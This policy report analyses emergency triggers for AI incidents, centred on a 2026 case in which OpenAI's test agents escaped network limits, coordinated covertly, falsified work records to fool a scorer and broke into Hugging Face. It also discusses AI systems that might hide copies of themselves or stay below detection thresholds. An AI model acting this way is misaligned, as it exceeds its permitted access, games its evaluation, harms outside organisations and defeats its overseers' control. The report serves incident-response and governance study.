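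METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) initially said that they were trying to get the test's solutions. Neither account suggests that they were trying to damage the company. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The break-in was still serious. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes agents running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, gaining administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloading four private code repositories. They also copied passwords, keys and some private data. The timeline below draws on that report, METR's report and OpenAI's first public statement.

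| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed |
| 26 May | Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet | At about this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and a security tool raised an alert about other activity | On-call staff linked the alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
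| 4–6 July | Artifactory crashed; OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, but their leaders did not grasp the importance of the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and agents reached the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
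| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | The public knew about the attack, but not whose agents had carried it out |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to files containing Hugging Face passwords and keys | Both companies realised that they were investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

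For several days, Hugging Face knew about the harm but not its source, and OpenAI didn't know that anything on its own computers had caused harm. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they found out when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

What OpenAI knew before 19 July is the least certain part of this timeline, because it rests on the company's own account. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's response to the incident, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. They could not confirm what staff knew in May or June, although they could confirm what the agents did in July.

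### Which criteria the attack would have met

The comparison below is this report's analysis of the published facts. Neither Gomez and colleagues nor any regulator made it, and a lawyer with access to OpenAI's records might disagree with it.

| Criteria | Part that fits best | Earliest date on which somebody had the facts | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deceiving the developer to get around controls | After 20 July | Arguable |
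| EU rules | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 July for the break-in at OpenAI; 20 July for Hugging Face | Arguable for the first; probable for the second |
| Eight criteria: alert | Near miss | 5 July | Probable |
| Eight criteria: escalation | No confirmed ability to shut the agents down, or severe harm | 20 July | Arguable |

**SB 53.** Deception is the only one of California's four kinds of incident that might fit. None of the accounts mentions stolen OpenAI weights, an injury or a death, and the damage that OpenAI describes seems far below $1 billion. METR found that agents had studied how to falsify records of their work, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small. ExploitGym tests hacking, so OpenAI could hardly argue that it had designed the test to provoke deception. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and the law applies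 only if their deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI could judge that only by reading the transcripts. If its 15 days to report began on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. The law also covers only models above a computing threshold. OpenAI has not said whether the research model behind most of the attack was above it, only that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

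The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits this case poorly. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. Whether the agents infringed fundamental rights would depend on whose private data they copied, and nobody can settle that legal question in a few days. The code of practice fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. If the count started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 25 July.

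The break-in at OpenAI may also have been a serious breach. Responders found it on 5 July, so a report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could object that it had contained the problem, and that the Act does not cover a research model it never meant to release. Even a prompt report might have changed little, because the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

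Of the eight criteria, the near-miss question would have provided the earliest grounds for an alert. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had created hidden accounts and could run commands in Artifactory. Other companies use the same product, and OpenAI told its maker about the flaw the next day. An assessor could reasonably have concluded that a severe incident had been narrowly avoided and could happen elsewhere, which would have justified an alert six days before the attack on Hugging Face.

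Escalation is harder to justify. Responders shut down much of the agents' activity on 20 July, which suggests that OpenAI was still in control. But after reporting on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, the company found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. From 20 to 29 July, OpenAI arguably lacked the *confirmed* ability that the framework demands. An assessor could defend a severity rating of either level 3 (significant harm that needs intervention) or level 4 (serious and possibly lasting harm).

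The question about patterns would have been of limited help. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, and the next known warning came on 27 June. That gap of 32 days is slightly longer than the window for a shared technical cause, which is about 30 days. OpenAI later found related activity between the two dates, but nobody had connected it at the time.

A duty to report would have added little by 20 July, because OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day. An earlier trigger could have made a bigger difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

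OpenAI is now writing internal triggers for attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to defeat another company's security. What the team saw around 26 May would probably have met the first two, 46 days before the attack. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both judgements were made with hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many similar warnings turned out to be harmless, so it is unclear how often such triggers would stop a test unnecessarily.

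### A delay that no threshold could remove

A case involving an Australian Medicare portal had a longer delay. The access took place on 18 June and was discovered in August, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the access. No trigger, however low its threshold, could have started a response before August, because nobody had the facts needed to apply it. Better monitoring might have shortened that part of the delay.

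The rest of the delay came after the discovery in August and lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on the exact date. A five-day deadline like the one in Europe's code would have expired before 10 September whatever that date was. California's 15-day deadline might not have, if the discovery came at the end of the month.

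## How sensitive should a trigger be, and when should it act automatically?

A trigger sensitive enough to stop OpenAI's tests in May 2026 might also have stopped many harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both false alarms, in which a plan takes effect without an emergency, and misses, in which an emergency occurs and the plan doesn't take effect. Planners can still work out which mistake would be worse. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to do this for AI, so every figure in the calculations below is illustrative.

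### A rule for activation

An official who activates a plan pays a cost, C, whether or not the emergency is real. A real emergency would do damage L, and acting now would avert a share of that damage, e. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, acting averts p × e × L on average. The official should therefore activate the plan when:

p × e × L > C

Suppose that suspending several large AI services for a week would cost $2 billion. The feared cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage, and the suspension would prevent half of it. Dividing the cost by the damage averted gives the threshold:

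$2 billion ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 4%

The official should act at any probability above 4%. At a probability of 5%, 19 out of 20 responses would be false alarms, which is hard to defend in public but still less harmful than missing the one real emergency. An official who waited until an emergency seemed more likely than not would be using a threshold more than twelve times too high.

A plan with several actions needs a threshold for each of them.

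| Action | Cost | Share of a $100 billion loss averted | Activate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one developer's tests for three days | $100 million | 10% | 1% |
| Suspend several large AI services for a week | $2 billion | 50% | 4% |
| Shut down a country's data centres | $60 billion | 90% | 67% |

The rule fails if officials treat human extinction as an infinite loss, because p × e × L then exceeds any finite cost, however small p is, and the plan is always active. Planners could cap L, or require evidence about the particular incident before doing the calculation. Any cap is somewhat arbitrary, but without one the rule gives the same result for a serious warning and a rumour. Planners should also count deaths caused by the response as part of its cost, because shutting down data centres could disrupt hospitals.

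A second difficulty is that nobody knows p, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. A range of estimates can still be enough to make some decisions. If experts' estimates run from 2% to 10%, all of them justify the three-day suspension in the table and none justifies shutting down the data centres. The experts disagree only about the week-long suspension, so better evidence would be most useful there.

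Companies and the public may also be slower to comply with an order after several false alarms. If that reduced the share of damage averted from 50% to 25%, the threshold for the week-long suspension would double to 8%. The harm from a false alarm therefore includes some of the damage from a later emergency.

### Why most alarms can be false

Emergencies are rare, so even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports of AI incidents, and two are real emergencies. It checks each report with an indicator, such as an automated search of the AI system's records. The indicator catches 90% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of the other reports. A second indicator is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

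| What the agency knows | Real emergencies, on average | Other reports, on average | Chance that the emergency is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report has arrived | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |
| The first indicator flags it | 1.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Both indicators flag it | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% |
| The first flags it and the second does not | 0.2 | 19.6 | 0.9% |

With one indicator, about eleven alarms in twelve are false, but the 8.3% chance that an alarm is real is still above the 4% threshold for the week-long suspension. An agency would be wrong to abandon the indicator just because most of its alarms are false.

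When both indicators are required, about 80% of alarms are real. The share of emergencies missed also rises from 10% to 19%, because some emergencies set off only one indicator. In this example the extra misses are worth accepting. Compared with acting on every first flag, waiting for both would cut the agency's spending on suspensions from about $44 billion to about $4 billion per 1,000 reports, while the damage averted would fall from about $90 billion to about $81 billion.

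That comparison assumes waiting does no harm. The activation rule compares acting now with never acting, but an official can often wait a day for a second test. Waiting remains the better choice here unless the delay cuts the share of damage averted from 50% to below about 31%, as it might in a fast-spreading attack.

The agency should treat a missing result from the second indicator differently from a negative one. If the second test finds nothing, the chance of an emergency falls to 0.9%, and the agency can stand down. If the test breaks, or the company that should run it does not respond, the chance stays at 8.3% and the agency should act. Treating a missing result as negative would also give companies a reason not to respond.

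The benefit also depends on the indicators being independent. If the second indicator repeated half of the first's false alarms, perhaps because both used the same faulty log, only about 14% of alarms would be real, instead of 80%. Two tests that a developer runs on the same records with the same software may be little better than one.

### Leaving time to prepare

For a capability threshold, planners also have to allow for progress while they prepare. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a government needs six months to get ready. The ability will double one and a half times in those six months, which multiplies it by about 2.8:

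1 ÷ 2^(6/4) ≈ 0.35

The threshold must therefore be about 35% of the dangerous level. If a model is at 35% today, its successors would reach about 71% in four months and 100% in six.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the threshold a lot. If the ability doubled every three months, the threshold would have to be 25%. With the original doubling time but tests only once every three months, a model could cross the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The government would then need nine months of warning instead of six, which lowers the threshold to about 21%.

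A threshold this low should trigger only preparations. Governments can raise the threshold by reducing the time they need. A government that had already written its orders and trained its staff, and needed only two months, could set it at 71%.

"35% of the dangerous level" makes sense only if the ability can be measured on a scale. METR's time horizon is one candidate. If models became dangerous once they could do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the threshold would be about 14 hours. Under METR's usual marking rule, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours, so an official could not have told whether the model had crossed the threshold.

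### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have a trigger that acts automatically. The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds for halting trading across American markets. Each is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the previous day's close. The table shows what they would mean after a close of 5,000 points.

| Fall in one day | Index reaches | What happens |
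|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The two shorter halts stop applying at 3:25 p.m., near the end of the trading day. After that, trading continues unless the index falls 20%, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

Automation suits this case because computers calculate the index continuously from public trades, so nobody has to argue about whether it has fallen 7%. A 15-minute halt also causes little disruption, and no official has to order it or lift it.

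A halt gives traders time to think but doesn't remove whatever frightened them. *What is Circuit Breakers?*, by the brokerage Moomoo, lists four halts triggered by 7% price falls as COVID-19 spread, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020.

AI developers could copy this design for some events. Software can detect an agent connecting to a forbidden address and pause its test within seconds, and staff can restart the test if the connection was harmless. A score that doubles when testers change the harness would make a poor automatic trigger, because people would still have to decide which score to use.

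### Missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

American missile warning combined automatic alarms with human decisions about how to respond. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks, automatically sent its warnings to other command centres. A memo to President Jimmy Carter, published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, describes this as the system's intended design.

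On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow reached NORAD's live displays. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later a CIA director, that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Accounts differ on whether this happened during the 1979 alarm or one in June 1980.

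According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers doubted the 1979 warning because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm and the radar sites detected no missiles. In the earlier calculation, these reasons correspond to a low base rate of emergencies and a negative second indicator.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers, showed two incoming missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered crews to board their bombers and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed in the aircraft.

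The duty controller could give that order without waiting for anyone. A 1980 Pentagon memo, also published by the National Security Archive, explains that bombers on the ground had to go to higher alert on any sign of missiles, however unlikely. The activation rule supports this precaution because starting the engines used some fuel and was easy to reverse, while waiting could have lost the bombers.

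*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs how officers dealt with less dramatic signals. There were three levels of conference call. Officers held between 1,500 and 2,000 of the lowest-level calls a year, and judged fewer than 100 of the events potentially threatening to North America. The second level brought in senior commanders. The third, which nobody had ever convened, would have brought in the president. Officers could tolerate thousands of false alarms because each led only to a telephone call between people already on duty.

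Human judgement did not always limit the response. On 3 June staff at every command post were convinced that the data were wrong, yet 24 minutes after the first display an officer raised the conference call to the second level. The Senate's investigators were told that this was meant to end the incident and make clear to everyone that there was no threat. It apparently had the opposite effect in the Pacific, where an airborne command post took off two minutes later. On 6 June the same fault recurred, and Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended. The 2023 article argues that operators relied too heavily on checklists that had no entry for cases where they did not trust the machine.

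Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, faced a harder decision on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Other satellites in the same system gave the same warning, and the computer assigned it the highest reliability rating, but radar had not confirmed it. According to Chatham House, Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50/50 but reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with so few missiles. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches, so their agreement was weak evidence of an attack.

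A 50% chance of a real attack would easily justify starting bomber engines, but it could not justify nuclear retaliation, which would do as much harm as the attack itself. Petrov was deciding only what to report, but reporting the attack as real would have moved his superiors closer to launching. The risks of activating an alert therefore include whatever the alert makes more likely. Even starting the engines carried some risk, since Soviet officers might have detected the American alert and raised their own.

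Tension between governments also affects how officials interpret an alarm. U.S.-Soviet relations, for example, were much worse in 1983 than in 1979. In the illustrative calculation, raising the number of real emergencies from 2 to 20 per 1,000 reports raises the chance that a single flag is real from about 8% to 48%. Officials are right to trust a flag more if emergencies have become more common. If they only expect an emergency because tension is high, they will believe false alarms when a mistaken response is most dangerous.

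### Circuit-breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes automatic responses to some kinds of AI emergency and deliberate responses to others. It covers cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible.

In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise, or people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. For example, trading agents from several companies might react to one another and drain a market of cash before anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which disconnect the systems automatically and allow a quick restart. The harm should stop once the systems can no longer affect one another.

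In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against people's efforts to stop it. It might learn the threshold for an automatic response and stay just below it, or hide copies of itself before anyone cuts its connection. Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, with higher-ranking officials authorising each one. Staff would keep every step in place until they had verified that the danger had gone.

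| Severity | Accidental: circuit-breakers | Adversarial: authorised escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: up to one data centre | Automatic kill switches and sandboxes | More monitoring; isolating the system |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; dividing up national networks | Cutting networks; denying the system computing power |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down electricity and production |

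He considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care. A possible exception is when people can no longer give the order themselves. If a circuit-breaker is compromised, he wants it to disconnect the system by default. That protects against an AI that sabotages the switch, but it also lets an ordinary fault cause a shutdown, so this default makes most sense where shutdowns do little harm.

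Gruetzemacher sets the threshold for each class at roughly the damage that the response would do. This resembles the activation rule when officials are certain of the emergency and can avert all of its damage (p and e both equal 100%). If they were only 50% sure and could avert only half the damage, the emergency would have to threaten four times as much damage as the response would do to justify acting.

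A larger problem is that his threshold counts damage already suffered, which no response can undo. The decision to act should depend on the damage still to come, and damage so far is useful mainly as evidence of how fast an incident is growing. Suppose a shutdown costs $2 billion and the damage from an incident doubles every day. Officials who waited for $2 billion of damage could have acted a week earlier, when the damage was about $16 million.

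The proposal also depends on knowing whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and acknowledges that it does not explain how to tell accidental incidents from adversarial ones. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have been hard to classify. OpenAI's agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned, which suggests an accident, but some also studied how to falsify records of their work.

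Officials can respond to a small incident before deciding whether it is adversarial. An automatic pause is a sensible first response in either case, because it causes little disruption and takes effect before the agents can adapt. The distinction matters more when staff want to restart. They could treat the incident as adversarial until they have ruled that out, which means looking for hidden copies of the agents before restoring any connection. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting restrictions before removing the threat would recreate the original problem.

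### Preventing abuse of emergency powers

Officials can also misuse a sensitive trigger. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, proposed limits on how American governors could use emergency powers over AI. Many state laws define a disaster to include almost any man-made event that threatens life or property. A declaration can then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property, even when those powers have nothing to do with the incident.

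The institute wants governors to base a declaration on objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a laboratory's warning that no outsider had examined. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also have a fixed expiry date, and every renewal would need another vote and new evidence. Legislatures would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

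Its main evidence comes from COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, when people were judging the limits by what they thought of the governors.

Emergencies need a fast response, and the Cato Institute says its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours. This is convincing for legislative approval and expiry, which come after the action, but less so for independent findings. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and METR had ten working days for a limited test of Claude Opus 5.5. If a governor had to wait for a finding that took as long as that test, the attack could be over before the response began.

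Starting with a short, cheap suspension removes most of this conflict. In the earlier example, suspending one developer's tests for three days costs $100 million, compared with $2 billion for the week-long suspension, so the threshold for the shorter one is 1% instead of 4%. A flag from the first indicator means an 8.3% chance of a real emergency, well above that 1% threshold. Independent testers then have three days to apply the second indicator. If it also flags the incident, the chance rises to 80% and officials can justify the longer suspension. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.9%, just below the 1% threshold, and the order lapses.

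The total cost is also much lower. Roughly 22 of every 1,000 reports would lead to a three-day suspension, for a total of about $2.2 billion. Suspending several large services for a week each time would cost about $44 billion.

Officials can turn short measures into long ones by repeating them. A law could prevent this by forbidding a second three-day order on the same evidence. It would also have to cover periods when the legislature is not in session, perhaps by letting members vote remotely.

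The two proposals conflict on how to end the response. The Cato Institute wants powers to lapse unless somebody renews them, while Gruetzemacher wants restrictions on an adversarial system to continue until somebody has verified that the system is safe. Restrictions without an expiry date can outlast the emergency, but if the expiry date is known, a hostile system can wait for it. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides copies of itself and revives them when the news reports that restrictions are ending.

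Planners could apply each default to a different kind of measure. Restrictions on other companies and the public would expire unless the legislature renewed them. The system that caused the emergency would stay isolated until independent testers cleared it, and its owner could ask a court to review the decision. Governors have much less to gain from keeping one faulty model switched off than from keeping a general power to suspend laws.

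### A complete AI trigger

The following hypothetical example fills in the six parts of a trigger for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. To use it, a government would need a law giving its cybersecurity agency the powers described.

| Part | Specimen trigger |
|---|---|
| What someone observes | Connections that AI agents make from a developer's training and testing systems to outside computers |
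| Threshold | For a pause: any connection that the developer has not authorised. For an order: an attempt to get past another organisation's security |
| Evidence required | For a pause: the developer's network records. For an order: also a matching record from the organisation or its internet provider; if none arrives within four hours, the developer's records are enough |
| Who decides, and by when | Software pauses the test immediately. The agency's duty officer decides on an order within four hours of the alert; if the officer makes no decision, the order takes effect |
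| Action | The order suspends all the developer's tests of AI agents for 72 hours. The developer preserves its records, and the agency warns every organisation that the agents contacted |
| End | Staff can restart a paused test once they have closed the route the agents used. An order lapses after 72 hours; an independent finding can extend it to 14 days, and only the legislature can extend it further. Agents that attacked another organisation stay isolated until independent testers clear them |

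The trigger automates only the pause, which does little harm and is easy to reverse. The order affects a whole company, so a person has time to examine the evidence and cancel the order. If nobody answers the call, the response still goes ahead, as it does under Vancouver's rule for smoke alarms.

In the events of 2026, the pause would have stopped the test around 26 May, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. If the pause had failed, the attack would have met the threshold for an order on 11 July.

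The first part, what someone observes, is the weakest. The developer owns the network and the records, so the other five parts depend on its monitoring. OpenAI says nobody there noticed when its agents regained internet access in July. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were attacking it, so it would not have known which developer to ask for records.

A separate monitor on the developer's outgoing connections would help, if neither the developer's staff nor its agents could alter its records. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory by late June, so a monitor running on the same system might have failed too. Even a well-protected monitor would have trouble detecting an agent that used a permitted connection for a forbidden purpose, because the network record would look normal.

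## Will governments and companies act when a red line is crossed?

Even a well-designed trigger fails if the people in charge decide not to act on it. The best-known case is a red line that President Barack Obama drew on 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war. He told reporters that starting to see "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would change his calculations.

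### The red line in Syria

In April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syrian forces had used small amounts of the nerve agent sarin. It wanted stronger evidence before acting. In June it said the agencies were highly confident that several small attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and it promised military support to the rebels.

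On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other counts were much lower. Obama prepared to bomb Syrian military targets, but on 29 August the British Parliament voted against joining him. Two days later he announced that he had decided to attack but would first ask Congress, which never held a full vote.

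On 9 September, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia took up the idea, and within days it had agreed on a plan with the United States and Syria had applied to join the treaty that bans chemical weapons. By June 2014, Syria had shipped out the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

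Obama's red line was an incomplete trigger. It indicated what to look for and who would decide, but it didn't specify how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch", what evidence would be enough or what the United States would do.

### Vague lines and precise lines

A vague red line encourages testing because a small violation is a low-risk way to find out where the line is. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never has an obvious moment to object. The small sarin attacks of early 2013 had a similar effect, whether or not Assad intended them as a test, because each killed too few people to make a war seem proportionate.

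A precise line has the opposite problem, because opponents can work out what they can safely do without crossing it. In January 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, described the parts of the western Pacific that American forces would defend and left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, although historians disagree about how much the speech mattered. In Syria, government forces dropped chlorine on several towns from 2014. Using chlorine as a weapon was illegal, but Syria had been allowed to keep its supplies because chlorine has ordinary industrial uses.

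Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, discussed this dilemma in *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014). In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Daniel Altman argued that states often get around a red line instead of openly breaking it. This is easiest when the line is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. A threshold for training compute is precise and fairly easy to check, but arbitrary. California's law begins at 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that wants to avoid it can stop at 9 × 10²⁵ and lose very little.

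Schelling's partial solution was to draw the line at a difference in kind. "No gas" is easier to maintain than "some gas" because nobody has to agree on how much, where or against whom. Similarly, *any* unauthorised connection sets off the pause in the specimen AI trigger, not just a "significant" number of them. This leaves developers little room to test the line, but it causes more false alarms.

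### What an unenforced line costs

Critics of Obama's decision argued that other governments would stop believing American threats. Political scientists disagree about how much a broken threat matters. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s to the 1960s and found that leaders judged a threat mainly by their opponent's current power and interests, not by whether the opponent had kept earlier promises. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo analysed a much larger set of disputes and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

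These findings are compatible if reputation matters most when the same parties meet again over similar stakes. An AI regulator is in that position because it deals with the same few companies every few months. A company that crosses one red line without penalty therefore has reason to doubt that the regulator will enforce the next one.

Obama's defenders consider the episode a success. Syria had refused to join the chemical weapons treaty for two decades, then agreed to join within weeks of the American threat. Air strikes could not have destroyed the stockpile without the risk of releasing the poison. Obama told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that he was proud of the decision, and that bombing someone to prove a willingness to bomb was a terrible reason to use force.

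The defenders are right that the threat achieved something an automatic strike probably would not have. But Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. In April 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin and killed more than 80 people. President Donald Trump responded within three days by firing 59 missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later Syrian forces killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma, according to international investigators, so one prompt punishment did not deter further chemical attacks either.

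The defence's useful point for an emergency plan is that officials should be free to accept a better outcome than the action they prepared. That freedom is dangerous if it also lets them do nothing. A plan could let them replace a planned suspension with another measure that protects people at least as well, and require them to publish their reasons.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

AI companies mostly draw red lines for themselves, whereas Obama drew one for Assad. A company that promises to stop training would hurt itself and help its rivals by keeping the promise.

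In 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop by itself while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also pointed out that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had become hostile to regulation, and that some of the strongest security measures would need government help. It replaced the pledge with a promise to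 publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told *Time* he was concerned that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

Anthropic's argument is strongest for dangers that every leading developer is about to create. If three companies are months away from a model that can help make a biological weapon, a pause by one of them would delay the danger only slightly. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own operations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and stopping OpenAI's tests would have prevented the attack, whatever its rivals were doing.

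The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check. They would have to know how far ahead Anthropic was, including its unreleased models, and its rivals don't disclose their own unreleased models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a comparable exception since April 2025. It lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly announces the change.

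Dropping a pledge is more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. But Anthropic removed the line as its models approached it, when a binding promise would have begun to matter. The company has not ruled out delays, and according to Gupta's report on Amodei's proposed "speed limits", it was also delaying its next frontier model.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, although it had made no general promise to pause after an incident. The table compares each stop or delay with the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework.

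| Step | What prompted it | Did a rule written beforehand require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training of models meant for release, announced on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | No. The framework lists no incident that stops training |
| Restrictions on GPT-6 Astra from 7 August | Suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack | Partly. The framework requires a halt at the Critical level, but not on suspicion |
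| Pause in training, testing and other uses of its most capable models with tools, announced by 25 September | An agent in a training run evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | No. "Undermining safeguards" is a research category without a threshold |
| Cancellation of the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No specific threshold. OpenAI must judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

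The restrictions on Astra are the only step that matches a stated capability threshold. The rule behind them is to "halt further development", and the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite it as a sign that companies have begun to put red lines into practice. But some work on Astra continued and OpenAI released it four weeks later, so the outcome was much milder than "halt" suggests.

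The cause of the September pause is less certain than it appears in the table. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked it to the evasion on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Neither kind of event is among the framework's thresholds. The reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report.

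These pauses are evidence that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch when no threshold clearly required it to. But it acted after a public attack, when senators and reporters were asking questions. In May and June, when only its own staff knew of the warning signs, it had continued testing.

Discretion also makes it hard to know when a pause should end. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has met that condition, and the company can lower its standard without breaking a rule. OpenAI is now writing internal triggers for agents that evade boundaries. These could reduce the problem if the company publishes them and lets someone else check them.

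### A call for lines that names none

Governments could remove some of the competitive pressure by setting the same limits for every company. The *Global Call* asks governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

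An obvious objection is that the call names no lines. A government can support red lines in general without giving up anything, and can later object to each specific proposal. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should define the lines together, and that the campaign does not endorse any in particular. They offer examples, such as a ban on AI systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. They also report that six workshops in five countries independently produced the same six areas of concern:

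- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- autonomous weapons that kill;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

Leaving out the details was a sensible way to collect signatures from people who disagree about them, but it postponed the hardest work. One of the organisers' examples would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces" repairs, but somebody would still have to decide how far behind repairs must fall before the line is crossed.

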